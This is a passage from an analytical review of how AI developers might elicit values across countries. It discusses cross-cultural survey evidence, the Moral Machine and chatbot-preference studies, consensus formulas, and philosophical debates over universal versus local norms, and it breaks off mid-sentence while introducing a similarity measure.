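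One of the review's most quoted examples may also be wrong. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, two equal lines look unequal because of the arrowheads at their ends. In a 1960s comparison, American students were highly susceptible to it, while San foragers of the Kalahari seemed not to see it at all. The usual explanation was that people who grow up among carpentered corners learn to see lines that way. In *Is visual perception WEIRD?*, Amir and Firestone (2025) argue that this explanation is almost certainly false, because the illusion also appears in other animals and in people born blind whose sight was later restored. They also find the old cross-cultural data inconsistent. In measurements from 1905, two forest-dwelling groups in India experienced the illusion more strongly than the English. The dispute continues, but claims of cultural difference evidently need as much checking as claims of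 universality.

*Many Labs 2* (Klein, Vianello and O'Donnell, 2018), the largest direct check of whether findings hold across countries, tried to replicate 28 published psychological findings with 15,305 participants in 36 countries and territories. Fifteen of the 28 replicated by the usual statistical test. The paper reports that results differed little between more and less WEIRD cultures, and that the size of an effect depended more on which effect it was than on who took part. This is good evidence against assuming that psychological findings never hold outside the country they came from. However, some of the uniformity doesn't show that findings carry over between countries, because an effect that doesn't exist won't vary between them.

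Experiments like these also measure a difference between two conditions, which can be the same in two countries where people hold very different views. Suppose that showing people real chatbot answers lowers support for a rule from 70 to 60 percent in one country and from 50 to 40 percent in another. The effect is a 10-point drop in both countries, but their levels of support still differ by 20 points. Value elicitation studies produce both kinds of result. A finding about method, such as whether deliberation changes people's minds, is more likely to hold in another country than the percentage who want a particular default, but each needs to be tested separately.

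### Can emigrants stand in for people at home?

Recruiting immigrants in a large country such as the United States, which has residents born almost everywhere, can be less expensive than testing abroad. But Indian Americans' answers may not match those of people in India, because emigrants differ from the people they left behind in two ways that are hard to separate.

First, people who leave a country may differ from those who stay. Docquier, Tansel and Turati (2017), in *Do Emigrants Self-Select along Cultural Traits?*, used Gallup polls from the Middle East and North Africa and found that people who intended to emigrate to rich countries were markedly less religious than their compatriots. They also held more egalitarian views about gender, but only in some groups, such as young people and single women. The polls measured intentions, and not everyone who wants to leave is able to. *Acculturation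 of hygiene norms among immigrants to Sweden* cites a similar pattern in Ghana, Senegal, Morocco and Egypt, where the typical would-be migrant was young, male and more likely to approve of unmarried women migrating. It recommends controlling for age, gender, education and modern values as a first step, but this has the same weakness as reweighting by religion.

The second is what happens after arrival. Inglehart and Norris (2009), in *Muslim integration into Western cultures*, compared Muslim migrants with people in 20 countries of origin and 22 Western destinations, and found that the migrants' basic social values lay roughly midway between the two. They conclude that migrants gradually absorb the host culture. Some of the difference between migrants and people in their countries of origin could have existed before departure, given what Docquier and colleagues found about who wants to leave.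 Under either explanation, migrants' answers don't represent those of people in the country of origin.

If emigrants in the invented example also stood halfway, 60 percent of them would support the default. Using their answers for everyone elsewhere would give an overall estimate of 62 percent, reducing the error from 16 points to 8. A researcher who knew that "halfway" was exactly right could extrapolate to 50 percent for people elsewhere, but nobody knows whether it is right for questions about AI, and extrapolating would more than double the sampling error. Migrants also don't all change their views at the same rate. *How much does culture matter for preferences for redistribution?* describes a standard scheme in which some adopt the host culture, some combine it with their own, some reject it, and some lose touch with both.

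Emigrants' answers also depend on where they now live. An Indian American asked whether a chatbot should recommend seeing a doctor may live ten minutes from one, while her cousin in an Indian village may not. So a migrant could answer differently from people in her home country even if her values had not changed.

Emigrants keep some of the values of the country they left. In the European Social Survey, according to *Integration gaps persist despite immigrants’ value assimilation*, immigrants differ from natives of the same age, gender and education, most of all in giving more weight to conservation (tradition, conformity and security). If migrants' values tend to fall between those of their old country and their new one, a large gap between Indian Americans and other Americans suggests that the gap between India and the United States is at least as large. Finding no gap would show very little,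 because the Indians who disagree with Americans may have stayed in India, or emigrants may have changed their minds after they left.

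## How much do preferences differ between and within countries?

How far a national survey's result is from the worldwide figure depends on how differently people in other countries would have answered. Social scientists have measured national differences in values for decades, but most of this work isn't about language models. Far fewer studies have shown people in several countries the same chatbot answers and asked which they prefer.

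### Maps of national values

The World Values Survey has surveyed nationally representative samples in almost 100 countries since 1981. Its questions include how important God is in a person's life, whether abortion is ever justifiable and how proud people are of their nationality. The political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel looked for answers that tend to go together and condensed ten indicators into two scores for each country, known as the Inglehart-Welzel dimensions.

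One dimension runs from traditional to secular-rational values. Traditional societies stress religion, family ties, respect for authority and national pride, and tend to reject divorce and abortion. Secular-rational societies put less weight on all of these. The other dimension runs from survival to self-expression values. Societies with survival values put economic and physical security first and tend to have low trust and little tolerance of outsiders, while those with self-expression values favour individual freedom, environmental protection, tolerance and a say in public decisions.

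Countries with a shared religious or cultural history tend to be close together on these two axes. Sweden is at the self-expression end, and Russia is among the countries closest to the survival end. The United States is far more traditional than most rich countries, with levels of religiosity and national pride similar to those in some developing countries. An American sample may therefore be a poor guide even to opinion in Western Europe.

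The main criticism of such maps is that they reduce each country to a single average point, which readers easily mistake for a trait that everyone there shares. Some critics add that the maps make poorer countries look backward. There is also a technical dispute about whether the data justify two dimensions, since a single scale of modernisation may fit nearly as well. Defenders can reply that national borders do matter, because regions of one country rarely mix with regions of another on the map, although each region's position is also an average that hides differences among its people.

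The same problem affects the best-known statistic about the map, that its two dimensions explain more than 70 percent of the variation between countries on the ten indicators. The calculation uses national averages, so it leaves out disagreement among people in the same country.

### Forty million decisions about cars

Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2018), in *The Moral Machine experiment*, asked people around the world how a self-driving car should behave. Visitors to their website saw a car whose brakes had failed and chose between two outcomes. In one dilemma, the car could stay on course and kill three elderly people who were crossing against the signal, or swerve and kill its passengers, a man, a woman and a boy. The website varied nine factors at once: the victims' species, number, age, gender, fitness and social status, whether they were passengers or pedestrians, whether the pedestrians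 were crossing legally, and whether the car had to swerve to spare them. The site was available in ten languages, and more than 2.3 million visitors from 233 countries and territories made almost 40 million choices.

Because the factors varied at random, the researchers could separate their effects. For age, the effect is

$$\Delta = P(\text{spared} \mid \text{young}) - P(\text{spared} \mid \text{old})$$

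averaged over everything else in the dilemmas. It came to 0.49. Since the car always spares one group or the other, visitors spared the young in roughly three of every four dilemmas that set young against old. The preferences for sparing humans over pets and more lives over fewer were also strong, while those for sparing pedestrians or staying on course were weak.

About 490,000 visitors gave their age, gender, education, income, politics and religion. None of these traits changed an effect by as much as 0.1, and none reversed the direction of a preference. If such traits hardly predict people's answers, reweighting a national sample by them will hardly change the result, and it can account for little of any gap between countries.

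Preferences did differ between countries. Awad and colleagues used an algorithm to group the 130 countries with at least 100 visitors each by how similar their preferences were. The cluster they call Western contains North America and much of Europe. The Eastern cluster includes Japan, Taiwan, Indonesia, Pakistan and Saudi Arabia, and the Southern cluster consists of Latin America, France and some places with French influence. The preference for sparing the young was much weaker in the Eastern cluster and stronger in the Southern one. People in Southern countries were also less inclined to spare humans over pets and more inclined to spare women. The preference for sparing people who crossed legally was about equally strong in all three clusters.

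The clustering algorithm doesn't show how large these gaps are. Before grouping the countries, the researchers rescaled each preference by how much it varied from country to country, so a preference on which countries nearly agreed counted as much as one on which they were far apart. Three clusters could therefore appear even if the share of people choosing each outcome differed fairly little between countries.

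The further a country is culturally from the United States, as measured by the World Values Survey, the more its visitors' decisions tended to differ from those of Americans. The rank correlation was 0.49, where zero means no relation and one a perfect match. Cultural distance therefore helps predict answers to a new moral question, but many countries will differ from the United States by more or less than predicted.

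How far these results can be trusted depends on who visited the website. Awad and colleagues relied on people who found the site by themselves or through friends who shared their results, rather than drawing a sample. Only 27 percent of those who gave their details were women, and the number of visitors ranged from 101 in one country to 448,125 in another. The researchers accept that their data may not represent any country's population, but they take the match with known cultural patterns as a sign of reliability. The match is a fair argument that the differences aren't pure chance. But if the site attracted students in one country and a wider public in another, some of the differences between countries come from who visited the site rather than from the populations as a whole.

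The format of the question can also affect the answers. Visitors had to choose who would die and could not ask the car to treat everyone alike. Bigman and Gray (2020), in *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, ran several studies with a revised format and concluded that the original format had produced the apparent preference for treating people unequally by age, gender and wealth. A developer who copied the website's percentages into a rule might build in a preference that many people do not have.

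### Fifteen thousand people and sixty everyday requests

*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct evidence about chatbots. The team, most of whom work at Meta, had YouGov recruit 3,000 adults in each of five countries: the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. The samples matched each country's population on age, gender, education and region, and in the United States also on race.

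The researchers wrote 60 everyday chatbot requests, such as how to draw up a budget, how to change a flat tyre, or what to say in a funny wedding toast for a groom one used to date. Each participant saw a random 20 and picked a favourite from four short answers to each. One was the default answer from Meta's Llama 3.3. For the other three, the researchers prompted the same model to write answers reflecting different values, then selected by hand one for each end of a value dimension and one balanced between the two. For 70 percent of the requests, the dimension was one of Inglehart and Welzel's. On budgeting, for instance, the survival answer puts rent, food and an emergency fund first, while the self-expression answer focuses on what brings the person joy and freedom. Professional translators put the text into French, Italian, Portuguese and Hindi, and half of the Indian participants read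 it in English.

Zhang and colleagues scored each participant on each dimension by averaging their choices, counting a secular-rational or self-expression choice as 1, a balanced choice as 0.5 and a traditional or survival choice as 0. In every country the scores were spread widely around the middle, and many people fell into each of the four combinations of values. The distributions looked much alike across the five countries, even though Inglehart and Welzel had derived the dimensions from differences between countries. Zhang and colleagues suggest this is because the requests were mundane, whereas the World Values Survey includes questions about God and abortion. If so, the gap between countries depends heavily on the topic, and researchers cannot infer people's preferences about chatbot answers from a map of national values.

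However, the spread within countries is probably exaggerated. About 14 of each participant's 20 requests concerned the two Inglehart-Welzel dimensions, and the researchers excluded every choice of the default answer, which removed many choices. They did this because the default usually leaned toward secular-rational or self-expression values, giving that side two of the four options. The last column of the table is an estimate that assumes people chose the default answer equally often on all topics.

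| Country | Choices that went to the default answer | Choices left to score, out of about 14 |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 61% | 5.5 |
| Italy | 53% | 6.6 |
| France | 51% | 6.9 |
| Brazil | 45% | 7.7 |
| India | 35% | 9.1 |

An American's position on each of the two dimensions is therefore the average of about three choices. If everyone picked at random from the three remaining answers, these averages would still vary widely, with a standard deviation of 0.24 on a scale from 0 to 1. Some of the variation in the published scores must therefore be noise. The survey shows that people given the same request choose different answers, but it is weaker evidence that any particular person consistently wants traditional answers.

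People may also have chosen answers for reasons other than their values, as Zhang and colleagues acknowledge. The self-expression answer about the flat tyre describes changing the tyre as a "meditative process" and gives no instructions. When a participant asked for a summary of the 2023 Women's World Cup, three answers discussed what the tournament meant for women, and only the default answer mentioned that Spain had won. Someone who preferred that answer may simply have wanted to know the result.

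The table also shows the study's clearest difference between countries. Americans chose the default answer 61 percent of the time and Indians 35 percent. The researchers set these choices aside, so the similarity they report between countries holds only for the remaining choices. The cause of the gap is unclear. Indians may want something different from a chatbot, translation may have changed the answers, or more of the Indian participants may have clicked at random without reading, which would pull their rate toward 25 percent.

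### What 21 models wrote

Zhang and colleagues then sent the same requests to 21 language models, including versions of GPT, Claude, Gemini and Llama. The newest Claude model they tested dates from February 2025, so current models may answer differently. The researchers used GPT-4o to compare each model's answer with the balanced answer that people had seen and decide which was more secular-rational or more self-expressive. GPT-4o's judgments matched the researchers' own labels 80 to 91 percent of the time.

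In English, nearly all the models' average scores leaned toward both secular-rational and self-expression values. This lean was weaker in French, Italian and Portuguese, and in Hindi some models moved toward traditional and survival values.

In the paper, the models' English answers match only 41 percent of human preference scores. The researchers counted a person as a match if they scored at least as high as the lowest-scoring model on each of the two dimensions. The other 59 percent were more traditional or more survival-oriented than every model.

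When the ordinary answer from Llama was among the options, Americans picked it more often than the other three combined, and even in India people chose it more often than chance would predict, so it would be wrong to conclude that 59 percent of people dislike what models write. Averaging also exaggerates the contrast between varied people and uniform models. A model's score averages its answers to all the requests, while a person's is based on only a handful, so the models would look more alike than the people even if both varied equally from one answer to the next.

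A separate test doesn't have this weakness. The researchers had each model answer every request four times, as a developer might when collecting preference data, and checked whether any of the four answers leaned toward a given value. Averaged across models, the four included a traditional answer only 15 percent of the time and a survival answer 30 percent of the time. Raters can choose only from the answers they see, so someone who wants religious comfort after a bereavement but sees four secular replies will pick a secular one, and the developer will record a preference for secular comfort. Zhang and colleagues found this problem even in PRISM, a dataset known for its varied raters, and reduced it through negatively correlated sampling, in which one model writes several deliberately different answers at once.

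### Does variety at home make a national sample good enough?

A sceptic might say that if people within each country disagree about as much as people worldwide do, one country is as good a place to ask as any other. A thousand Americans will include people who are devout, secular, cautious and adventurous. On this view, surveying people in Brazil and India as well costs more and finds the same disagreements.

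The argument relies on a quantity that can be calculated, the between-country share of variance. Score each person 1 if they support some default and 0 if they don't. Let $w_c$ be country $c$'s share of the target population, $p_c$ the support there and $P$ the support overall. The total variance then splits into two parts:

$$P(1-P) = \sum_c w_c (p_c - P)^2 + \sum_c w_c\, p_c(1 - p_c)$$

The first sum measures how far the countries are from the overall figure, and the second measures how much people disagree within each country. The between-country share, $B$, is the first sum divided by the total.

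If 45 percent of people support a default in one country and 55 percent support it in another of equal size, overall support is 50 percent and the total variance is 0.25. Each country is 0.05 from the overall figure, so the first sum is 0.05² = 0.0025 and $B$ is 1 percent. Although country explains almost none of the variance, a majority opposes the default in the first country and a majority supports it in the second. A researcher who surveyed only one country would recommend for or against the default depending on which one they surveyed.

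Real data on how often people chose the default Llama answer show the same thing. With the five countries weighted equally, people chose it 49 percent of the time, and country explains about 3 percent of the variance in whether they did. Yet people chose it more than half the time in the United States, Italy and France, and less than half the time in Brazil and India.

$B$ can be small even when the error is large, because $B$ measures how much knowing someone's country helps in guessing that one person's opinion. Value elicitation usually aims to estimate a total over many people. In the example with 45 and 55 percent, knowing the country raises the chance of a correct guess only from 50 to 55 percent, but the totals differ by ten points, which is enough to decide most elections.

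For a country with share $w$ of the users, compared with everyone else as a single group, the error from using its figure for all users follows directly from $B$:

$$|p_{in} - P| = \sqrt{B\,P(1-P)\,\frac{1-w}{w}}$$

Suppose the surveyed country has a fifth of the users and opinion overall is evenly split. If $B$ is 1 percent, the national figure is off by 10 percentage points, and if $B$ is 4 percent, it is off by 20. In the earlier invented example, where 70 percent of users in country A and 50 percent elsewhere supported a default, $B$ was 2.6 percent and the error was 16 points. So even if Zhang and colleagues had reported a between-country share of a few percent, that would not have justified relying on a national sample. The error would be negligible only if $B$ were very close to zero or the surveyed country had most of the users.

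Rules with a cut-off are especially sensitive to small differences between countries. Collective Constitutional AI, Anthropic's experiment with a thousand Americans, included statements with a group-aware consensus score above 0.723. A statement with 87 percent support in each of two opinion groups scores 0.76 and would be included, while one with 82 percent support in each scores 0.67 and would not. Two countries that differed by those five points would get different constitutions, even though more than four in five people in both agreed with the statement and country explained about half a percent of the variance in responses.

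### What variety within countries is good for

A sample from one country is useful for some purposes. Researchers can learn a great deal in one large country about which views exist and what reasons people give for them. They can also use a varied national sample to test answers written to reflect different values. If a model adapts to each user, asking users what they want is much better than inferring it from their nationality.

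A study of one country cannot show how common a preference is among users worldwide. Suppose 2 percent of people in country A want a chatbot to refer to religious teaching when they ask for personal advice, and 30 percent of users elsewhere do. A survey of a thousand people in A will include about 20 who hold this view, which is enough to discover it and perhaps to understand it, but in a vote it will look like a fringe opinion. If A has a fifth of the users, a developer who dropped the view for lack of support would be ignoring about 24 percent of all users.

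Because people within a country disagree, national averages, including those on cultural maps, can also misrepresent what residents want. If 40 percent of a country's residents wanted a traditional answer, 40 percent a secular one and 20 percent a balanced one, the national average would be exactly in the middle, and a model built to match it would give 80 percent of residents an answer they did not choose. Asking people in more countries would not fix this if the developer then gave each country its own average. Indians chose the ordinary Llama answer about a third of the time, so a single default for all Indian users would have to serve both those who chose it and those who did not, and the model could not distinguish between them just by knowing that a user was in India.

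## When does a value count as a general rule?

Even within a single country, people want different things from a chatbot, yet its developer still has to write some instructions that apply to every user worldwide. A value that nearly everyone agrees with may still not work as a general rule, because people can agree with the same sentence and want the model to do different things.

### One request, three kinds of rule

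Suppose a 26-year-old woman tells a chatbot that she wants to marry a man her parents object to, and asks what she should do. Several principles could bear on the reply.

People in different countries agree on some principles and on how to apply them. For example, if a woman asks whether the law where she lives lets her marry without her parents' permission, the model should not make up an answer. She needs the real one, and even parents who wish she hadn't asked would gain little from an invented law. Readers in Lagos and Lyon could agree on whether a given reply broke this rule.

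Other principles are shared only in their wording. Collective Constitutional AI turned "AI should be respectful" into a training principle, and most people in any country would probably support it. One reader may think a respectful reply leaves the decision to the woman and helps her plan how to tell her parents. Another may want the reply to speak deferentially of her parents and suggest that an aunt or a religious leader they trust approach them first. Each could find the other's reply disrespectful, either to her or to her parents. If 95 percent of people in each of two countries agree with the principle, but 80 percent in one and 30 percent in the other prefer the reply that leaves the decision to her, the two populations agree on the wording but differ on which reply is respectful. The model will apply whichever reading it learned in training.

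People also openly disagree about some principles. A model cannot follow both "An adult should not marry against her parents' wishes" and "Parents have no say in whom an adult marries," and better wording won't reconcile them. A developer might avoid choosing by having the model set out the woman's options and ask what matters to her. Many people on both sides could accept this, but it isn't neutral, because helping her weigh the options treats the decision as hers.

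To tell a shared rule from a shared phrase, researchers have to ask about actual replies as well as the sentence.

### Consensus depends on who is polled

Researchers who put statements to a vote must also decide how much agreement is enough. Group-aware consensus multiplies the groups' agreement rates. An example with invented numbers shows what happens to this score when researchers add groups but keep Collective Constitutional AI's cut-off of 0.723.

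Suppose 90 percent of each of two groups agree that the model should leave the marriage decision to the woman. The score is 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, so the statement becomes a rule. The researchers then recruit in another country, and a third group forms in which 60 percent agree. The score drops to 0.81 × 0.6 = 0.486. The rule fails even though none of the original participants has changed their mind, because the first score measured agreement only among the people the researchers had invited.

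Now suppose there are ten groups, and 95 percent of each agree. The score is 0.95 multiplied by itself ten times, or about 0.60, so this statement fails too, though nearly everyone agrees with it. With a fixed cut-off, a study with ten groups demands far more agreement from each than a study with two. Researchers can correct for this by taking the geometric mean of the $k$ agreement rates:

$$\left(\prod_{g=1}^{k} p_g\right)^{1/k}$$

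The matching threshold is $\sqrt{0.723} \approx 0.85$, however many groups there are.

| Agreement in each group | Product (needs 0.723) | Geometric mean (needs 0.85) |
|---|---|---|
| Two groups at 0.9 | 0.81, passes | 0.90, passes |
| Two at 0.9, one at 0.6 | 0.486, fails | 0.79, fails |
| Ten at 0.95 | 0.60, fails | 0.95, passes |
| Nine at 0.95, one at 0.4 | 0.25, fails | 0.87, passes |

With the geometric mean, the statement that ten groups support now passes, but the one that divides the third group still fails. That seems right, since the third group's doubts are real. However, averaging also lets many groups outvote one. In the last row, the statement passes even though 60 percent of one group do not agree with it. Researchers could prevent this by requiring 85 percent agreement in every group, but then any group could veto a rule that everyone else wants. Choosing a formula therefore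 requires a moral judgment about whether a group should have that power.

In a real study, the newcomers might not form a separate third group. Polis sorts everyone again when new participants arrive, so existing groups can split or merge, and the new groups need not follow national borders. Suppose the two original groups have 500 members each and only 100 newcomers join, of whom 60 agree. If the algorithm puts all the newcomers into one existing group, agreement there falls from 90 to 85 percent and the score becomes 0.9 × 0.85 = 0.765. The statement still passes, and the newcomers' doubts have almost no effect.

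### Morals found in sixty societies

A universalist could reply that researchers need not worry about every new group, because some values appear in every society studied. Curry, Mullins and Whitehouse (2019), in *Is It Good to Cooperate?*, offer the best evidence for this view. They argue that morality is a collection of solutions to problems of cooperation that all human societies face. They use game theory, the mathematics of strategic choice, to distinguish several such problems, and from these they predict seven values: helping relatives, helping one's group, returning favours and injuries, being brave, deferring to superiors, dividing disputed goods fairly and respecting property.

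To test the prediction, they searched an archive of ethnographies, the detailed accounts anthropologists write after living in a society. They read 3,460 paragraphs on ethics and norms from 60 societies in six regions. In 962 cases, a paragraph described one of the seven behaviours as morally good or bad, and in 961 of those the behaviour was described as good. The exception came from Chuuk, in Micronesia, where one ethnographer wrote that people admired open theft as a show of dominance. Seven other paragraphs about Chuuk described respect for property as good.

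This is strong evidence that few if any societies condemn these behaviours in general, but much weaker evidence that every society actively values all seven. The texts documented an average of only 4.4 per society, and fair division in just nine of the 60. Curry and colleagues attribute this mainly to gaps in the ethnographies. Their standard of evidence was also low, since they counted the mere mention of "family loyalty" as evidence that people thought it good. They could not measure how strongly people held a value or how many members of a society rejected it.

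The woman's parents could appeal to at least two of the seven values, because the researchers counted respect for parents as deference and siding with one's family as helping relatives. She could answer that her parents also have a duty to help relatives. None of the seven values concerns the choice of a spouse, and Curry and colleagues leave sexual ethics to future work. In a comment published with the article, the psychologist Paul Bloom objects that morality covers more than cooperation, since no culture is indifferent to sexual conduct. He also asks what would refute the theory, given that some utilitarians deny that kinship has special moral weight and some anarchists reject deference.

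The theory allows societies to rank the seven values differently, and predicts that they will where people face different problems. The researchers had the impression that some societies ranked family above group and others ranked it below. They also found 18 more passages in which the values conflicted, and in half of these the conflict was between family and group. So a developer could reasonably tell a model to take family obligations seriously everywhere, but the study doesn't establish a worldwide rule for how much those obligations should weigh against the woman's own wishes.

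### Fair principles instead of true ones

Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment*, looks for a fair way to choose principles for AI. He argues that developers should not try to find the true moral theory and build it into machines. Even someone who had found it could not persuade everyone else by evidence and reason alone because, as the political philosopher John Rawls observed, reasonable people hold different beliefs about how to live. An AI built on one doctrine would impose it on people who reject it, and if the technology is powerful, this could become a form of domination.

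Rawls's solution for the state was an overlapping consensus, in which people with different religions and philosophies accept the same principles for a limited purpose, each for their own reasons. For example, a devout Muslim and an atheist might both accept that a chatbot must not lie to the woman to influence her choice. The Muslim might think that God forbids deceit, and the atheist that deceit would prevent her from deciding for herself. Their reasons can differ as long as they agree on what the principle requires. "Be respectful" is not yet an overlapping consensus, because people who accept it do not yet agree on what it requires.

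Gabriel raises the same doubt about published ethics codes for AI. A review of 84 codes found convergence on transparency, fairness, avoiding harm, responsibility and privacy, but he asks whether such words are "placeholders" that conceal disagreement. People who endorse fairness may disagree about whether it only rules out biased procedures or also concerns who gains and loses from AI. Companies produced the largest share of the codes, and Africa, South and Central America and Central Asia were underrepresented. He concludes that it may be premature to speak of an overlapping consensus on AI. A real consensus would have to include many cultures, give concrete guidance and keep its support after people had seen the principles in practice.

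*The Challenge of Value Alignment* (2021) adds that a consensus has real value only if it comes out of deep and inclusive discussion, both because the people affected have a right to speak and because nobody has a monopoly on the truth. Collective Constitutional AI included no such discussion, so repeating it in every country would still not meet this standard.

Gabriel also considers what people would choose behind Rawls's "veil of ignorance", without knowing their own beliefs or place in society. Someone choosing principles for the marriage case would not know whether she would be the daughter or the mother, or what religion she would have. Gabriel expects people in this position to want AI to be safe and to rule out actions that benefit nobody, and, more tentatively, to keep opportunities for human control. Few people would dispute these principles, but they barely narrow down the reply.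 A vote could settle more and give the result legitimacy, but someone must first decide who votes and how, and voting on that would raise the same question.

A traditionalist can object that the approach takes sides from the start because it assumes that people are free and equal. Someone who believes that a daughter must obey her parents about marriage rejects that assumption. Gabriel's defenders can answer that a procedure which gave the parents more say than the daughter would decide the matter before anyone discussed it. This is a good answer, but it rests on a moral commitment to equality, so the traditionalist has no reason to find it neutral.

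### Human rights as a floor

Human rights are the most developed candidate for a worldwide overlapping consensus. Their supporters treat them as a minimum of protection that everyone is owed, beyond which societies can make their own choices. Gabriel notes that most people accept that everyone deserves some protection from violence, and that scholars have found justifications for human rights in African, Islamic, Western and Confucian thought.

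The Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which the United Nations adopted in 1948, gives adults the right to marry and requires the free and full consent of both spouses. A developer could derive a few general rules from this. In every country, the model would refuse to help the woman's parents confine her or force her to marry someone else, and it would tell her how to get help if she mentioned threats.

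These rules leave open most questions that come up in ordinary conversations about marriage, such as whether the model should recommend a go-between or how much it should dwell on the harm of losing her family. Gabriel describes a trade-off between rights against being harmed, which have wide support but rule out only certain actions, and rights to goods such as health care, which would give developers more guidance but have less support. Human rights also mainly concern how states treat individuals, so someone has to work out what they require of a chatbot.

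Defenders can reply that a floor is supposed to be low, and that it can rise. The philosopher Henry Shue understands human rights as guarantees against "standard threats", which change over time. Gabriel suggests that if AI creates new threats of this kind, people may be owed protections that they never had to claim against the state.

### Who speaks for the local norm?

Sceptics doubt that societies share even a minimal set of values. In 1947 the board of the American Anthropological Association warned that one society may consider antisocial what another regards as a human right. Curry and colleagues quote this statement alongside the philosopher Jesse Prinz, who wrote in 2007 that examples of moral universals were hard to find.

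Relativists and pluralists draw different conclusions from this variety. A moral relativist thinks actions are right or wrong only by the standards of some society, so a rule written in San Francisco has no authority in Dhaka. A pluralist thinks family loyalty, piety and independence are all genuine values, but no single way of ranking them is correct. On this view, a general rule that fixes one ranking wrongs people who reasonably live by another.

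The findings on cooperation count against the claim that societies share no values, but they cannot refute relativism as a moral theory. If every society praised deference to parents, it would not follow that the woman ought to defer. Disagreement between societies also does not prove that each is right about its own members.

A more practical difficulty for relativism is that somebody has to state what a society's standards are. On marriage, parents, elders, clergy or officials are likely to do this, and they often have the most to gain from obedience. The woman belongs to the society as much as they do, so a model that advised her to follow the local norm would be taking her parents' side in a dispute within their own society. Gabriel makes a similar point about governments, denying that governing a territory in itself gives anyone the right to determine how AI is used there. He thinks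 developers may have to build in limits on oppressive practices, even those with wide support.

Polling less powerful people helps, but it may not be enough. Gabriel cites the economist Amartya Sen's observation that people who have had few opportunities may learn to want less than they are entitled to. A woman who has never met anyone who defied their parents may say that she doesn't want to choose her own husband. Gabriel also warns against automatically counting people's preferences about how others live. A thousand neighbours who disapprove of her marriage should not override her choice merely because they outnumber her.

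Relativists are accused of defending the powerful, but they have a good reply, which is that powerful people write general rules too. At present these people are mostly employees of a few companies, and "universal value" can be a polite name for what an American company wants, just as "local norm" can be one for what a patriarch wants. Pluralists are in a stronger position than relativists because they don't have to treat a whole society as having one view, and can count a daughter's values as well as her parents'. Pluralism naturally leads to having few general rules and leaving users plenty of room to choose. But this favours individual choice, so a community that wants its norms to bind its members will not see it as a compromise.

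### What people would do, and what they think others expect

In *Whose Norms?*, Borah, Augenstein and Mihalcea (2026) measured the gap between local norms and what local people want. They recruited 200 people in Brazil, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States. Each participant considered seven everyday situations, from a pool of 63, set in their own country, a nearby one or a distant one. In each situation, one option followed a documented local norm and the other followed a personal preference that OpenAI's GPT-4o had written to clash with the norm. Participants said which option they would choose themselves and which they thought most people in the situation would consider appropriate.

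| Participants' country | Would choose the preference themselves | Think most people would find the preference appropriate | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brazil | 42.1% | 30.0% | +12.1 points |
| India | 23.9% | 18.6% | +5.3 |
| United Kingdom | 23.9% | 21.8% | +2.1 |
| United States | 22.9% | 26.8% | −3.9 |
| South Africa | 33.9% | 41.1% | −7.2 |

In one situation set in Brazil, a host offers coffee to a guest who avoids caffeine late in the day. Only 20 percent of the Brazilians who saw it would accept the coffee, but 80 percent thought most people would consider it appropriate to accept. A developer who asked only about the norm would have concluded that Brazilians want to drink the coffee.

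By contrast, Americans and South Africans followed the norm more often than they thought others expected. Borah and colleagues suggest that some people choose the polite action even when they don't believe it is required. The results do not fit the common idea that people in individualistic countries put their own preferences first, since the United States scores far higher than Brazil on the usual index of individualism.

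The smaller differences may be due to chance. If the participants were spread evenly, about 40 people in each country answered seven pairs of questions, which gives each difference a margin of error of roughly seven or eight points. Only Brazil's difference is clearly larger than that. The number of answers is also uncertain. Borah and colleagues report 4,098 valid judgements, but 200 people answering two questions about each of seven situations would give 2,800, and the paper does not explain the discrepancy.

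Their comparison of familiar and foreign settings is more useful for judging claims about local norms.

| Setting | Would follow the norm themselves | Think most people would find the norm appropriate | Average agreement among participants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own country | 66.0% | 69.3% | 80–81% |
| Nearby country | 74.5% | 77.7% | 89–91% |
| Distant country | 79.3% | 73.9% | 88–89% |

The instructions told participants which option followed the local expectation. Even so, in almost a third of judgements about their own country, they said most others would find the alternative appropriate. They also agreed with one another least when judging their own country. Borah and colleagues think familiarity makes norms feel negotiable, while people tend to defer to foreign customs they know only by name. The norms chosen for these five countries may also have been unusually contestable or badly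 described. Many of the published percentages for single situations are multiples of a fifth or a sixth, which suggests only five or six people judged some situations.

In a statistical model of all the answers, the country where the situation took place was the strongest predictor of whether people followed the norm. The participant's own country also mattered, while age and gender had no significant effect. These results don't show what people want from a chatbot, because nobody asked participants about that. A Brazilian who would decline the coffee might still want a chatbot to warn foreign visitors that declining could seem rude.

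Borah and colleagues also gave the situations to six language models, most of them small. On average, the models chose the personal preference 32.6 percent of the time when answering for themselves but judged it socially appropriate only 15.3 percent of the time. With the five countries weighted equally, the human figures were about 29 and 28 percent. The models therefore portrayed society as much less tolerant of personal preferences than the participants did. They also poorly predicted which situations divided people. The best model, GPT-5.4-mini, had a correlation of 0.24 with human disagreement. Asking models to answer as a person from a particular country did not reliably bring their answers closer to human ones.

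On a much larger set of situations, the models were least willing to let people follow their own preferences in their own country, and were more lenient with foreigners. Participants in the human study, by contrast, followed norms least at home. The version of Meta's Llama that the researchers tested upheld local norms most often in Bangladesh, South Sudan, Pakistan, Sri Lanka and Saudi Arabia, and allowed preferences most often in Australia, Brazil, New Zealand, Canada and the United States.

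In one of these situations, which is close to the woman's request, people in China want to plan a wedding privately, although the families would customarily be expected to help. DeepSeek's model always allowed this, Llama and Alibaba's Qwen did so 44 percent of the time, and the models from Mistral and the Allen Institute for AI never did. Across the larger set of situations, too, the answer depended more on the model than on the country.

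## Whose values do current models express to users elsewhere?

To find out whose values a model expresses, researchers usually ask it questions from opinion polls already conducted in many countries. They then look for the countries whose residents gave answers most similar to the model's.

### Comparing a model with a country

Durmus, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models*, compiled GlobalOpinionQA, a set of 2,556 multiple-choice questions from the Pew Research Center and the World Values Survey, with the share of people in each country who gave each answer. The researchers, who worked at Anthropic, gave the questions to one of the company's models and recorded the probability it assigned to each option. If $P$ is the model's set of probabilities for a question, $Q$ the shares in a country and $M$ the average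 of the two, the similarity is one minus a quantity called the Jensen-Shannon distance:

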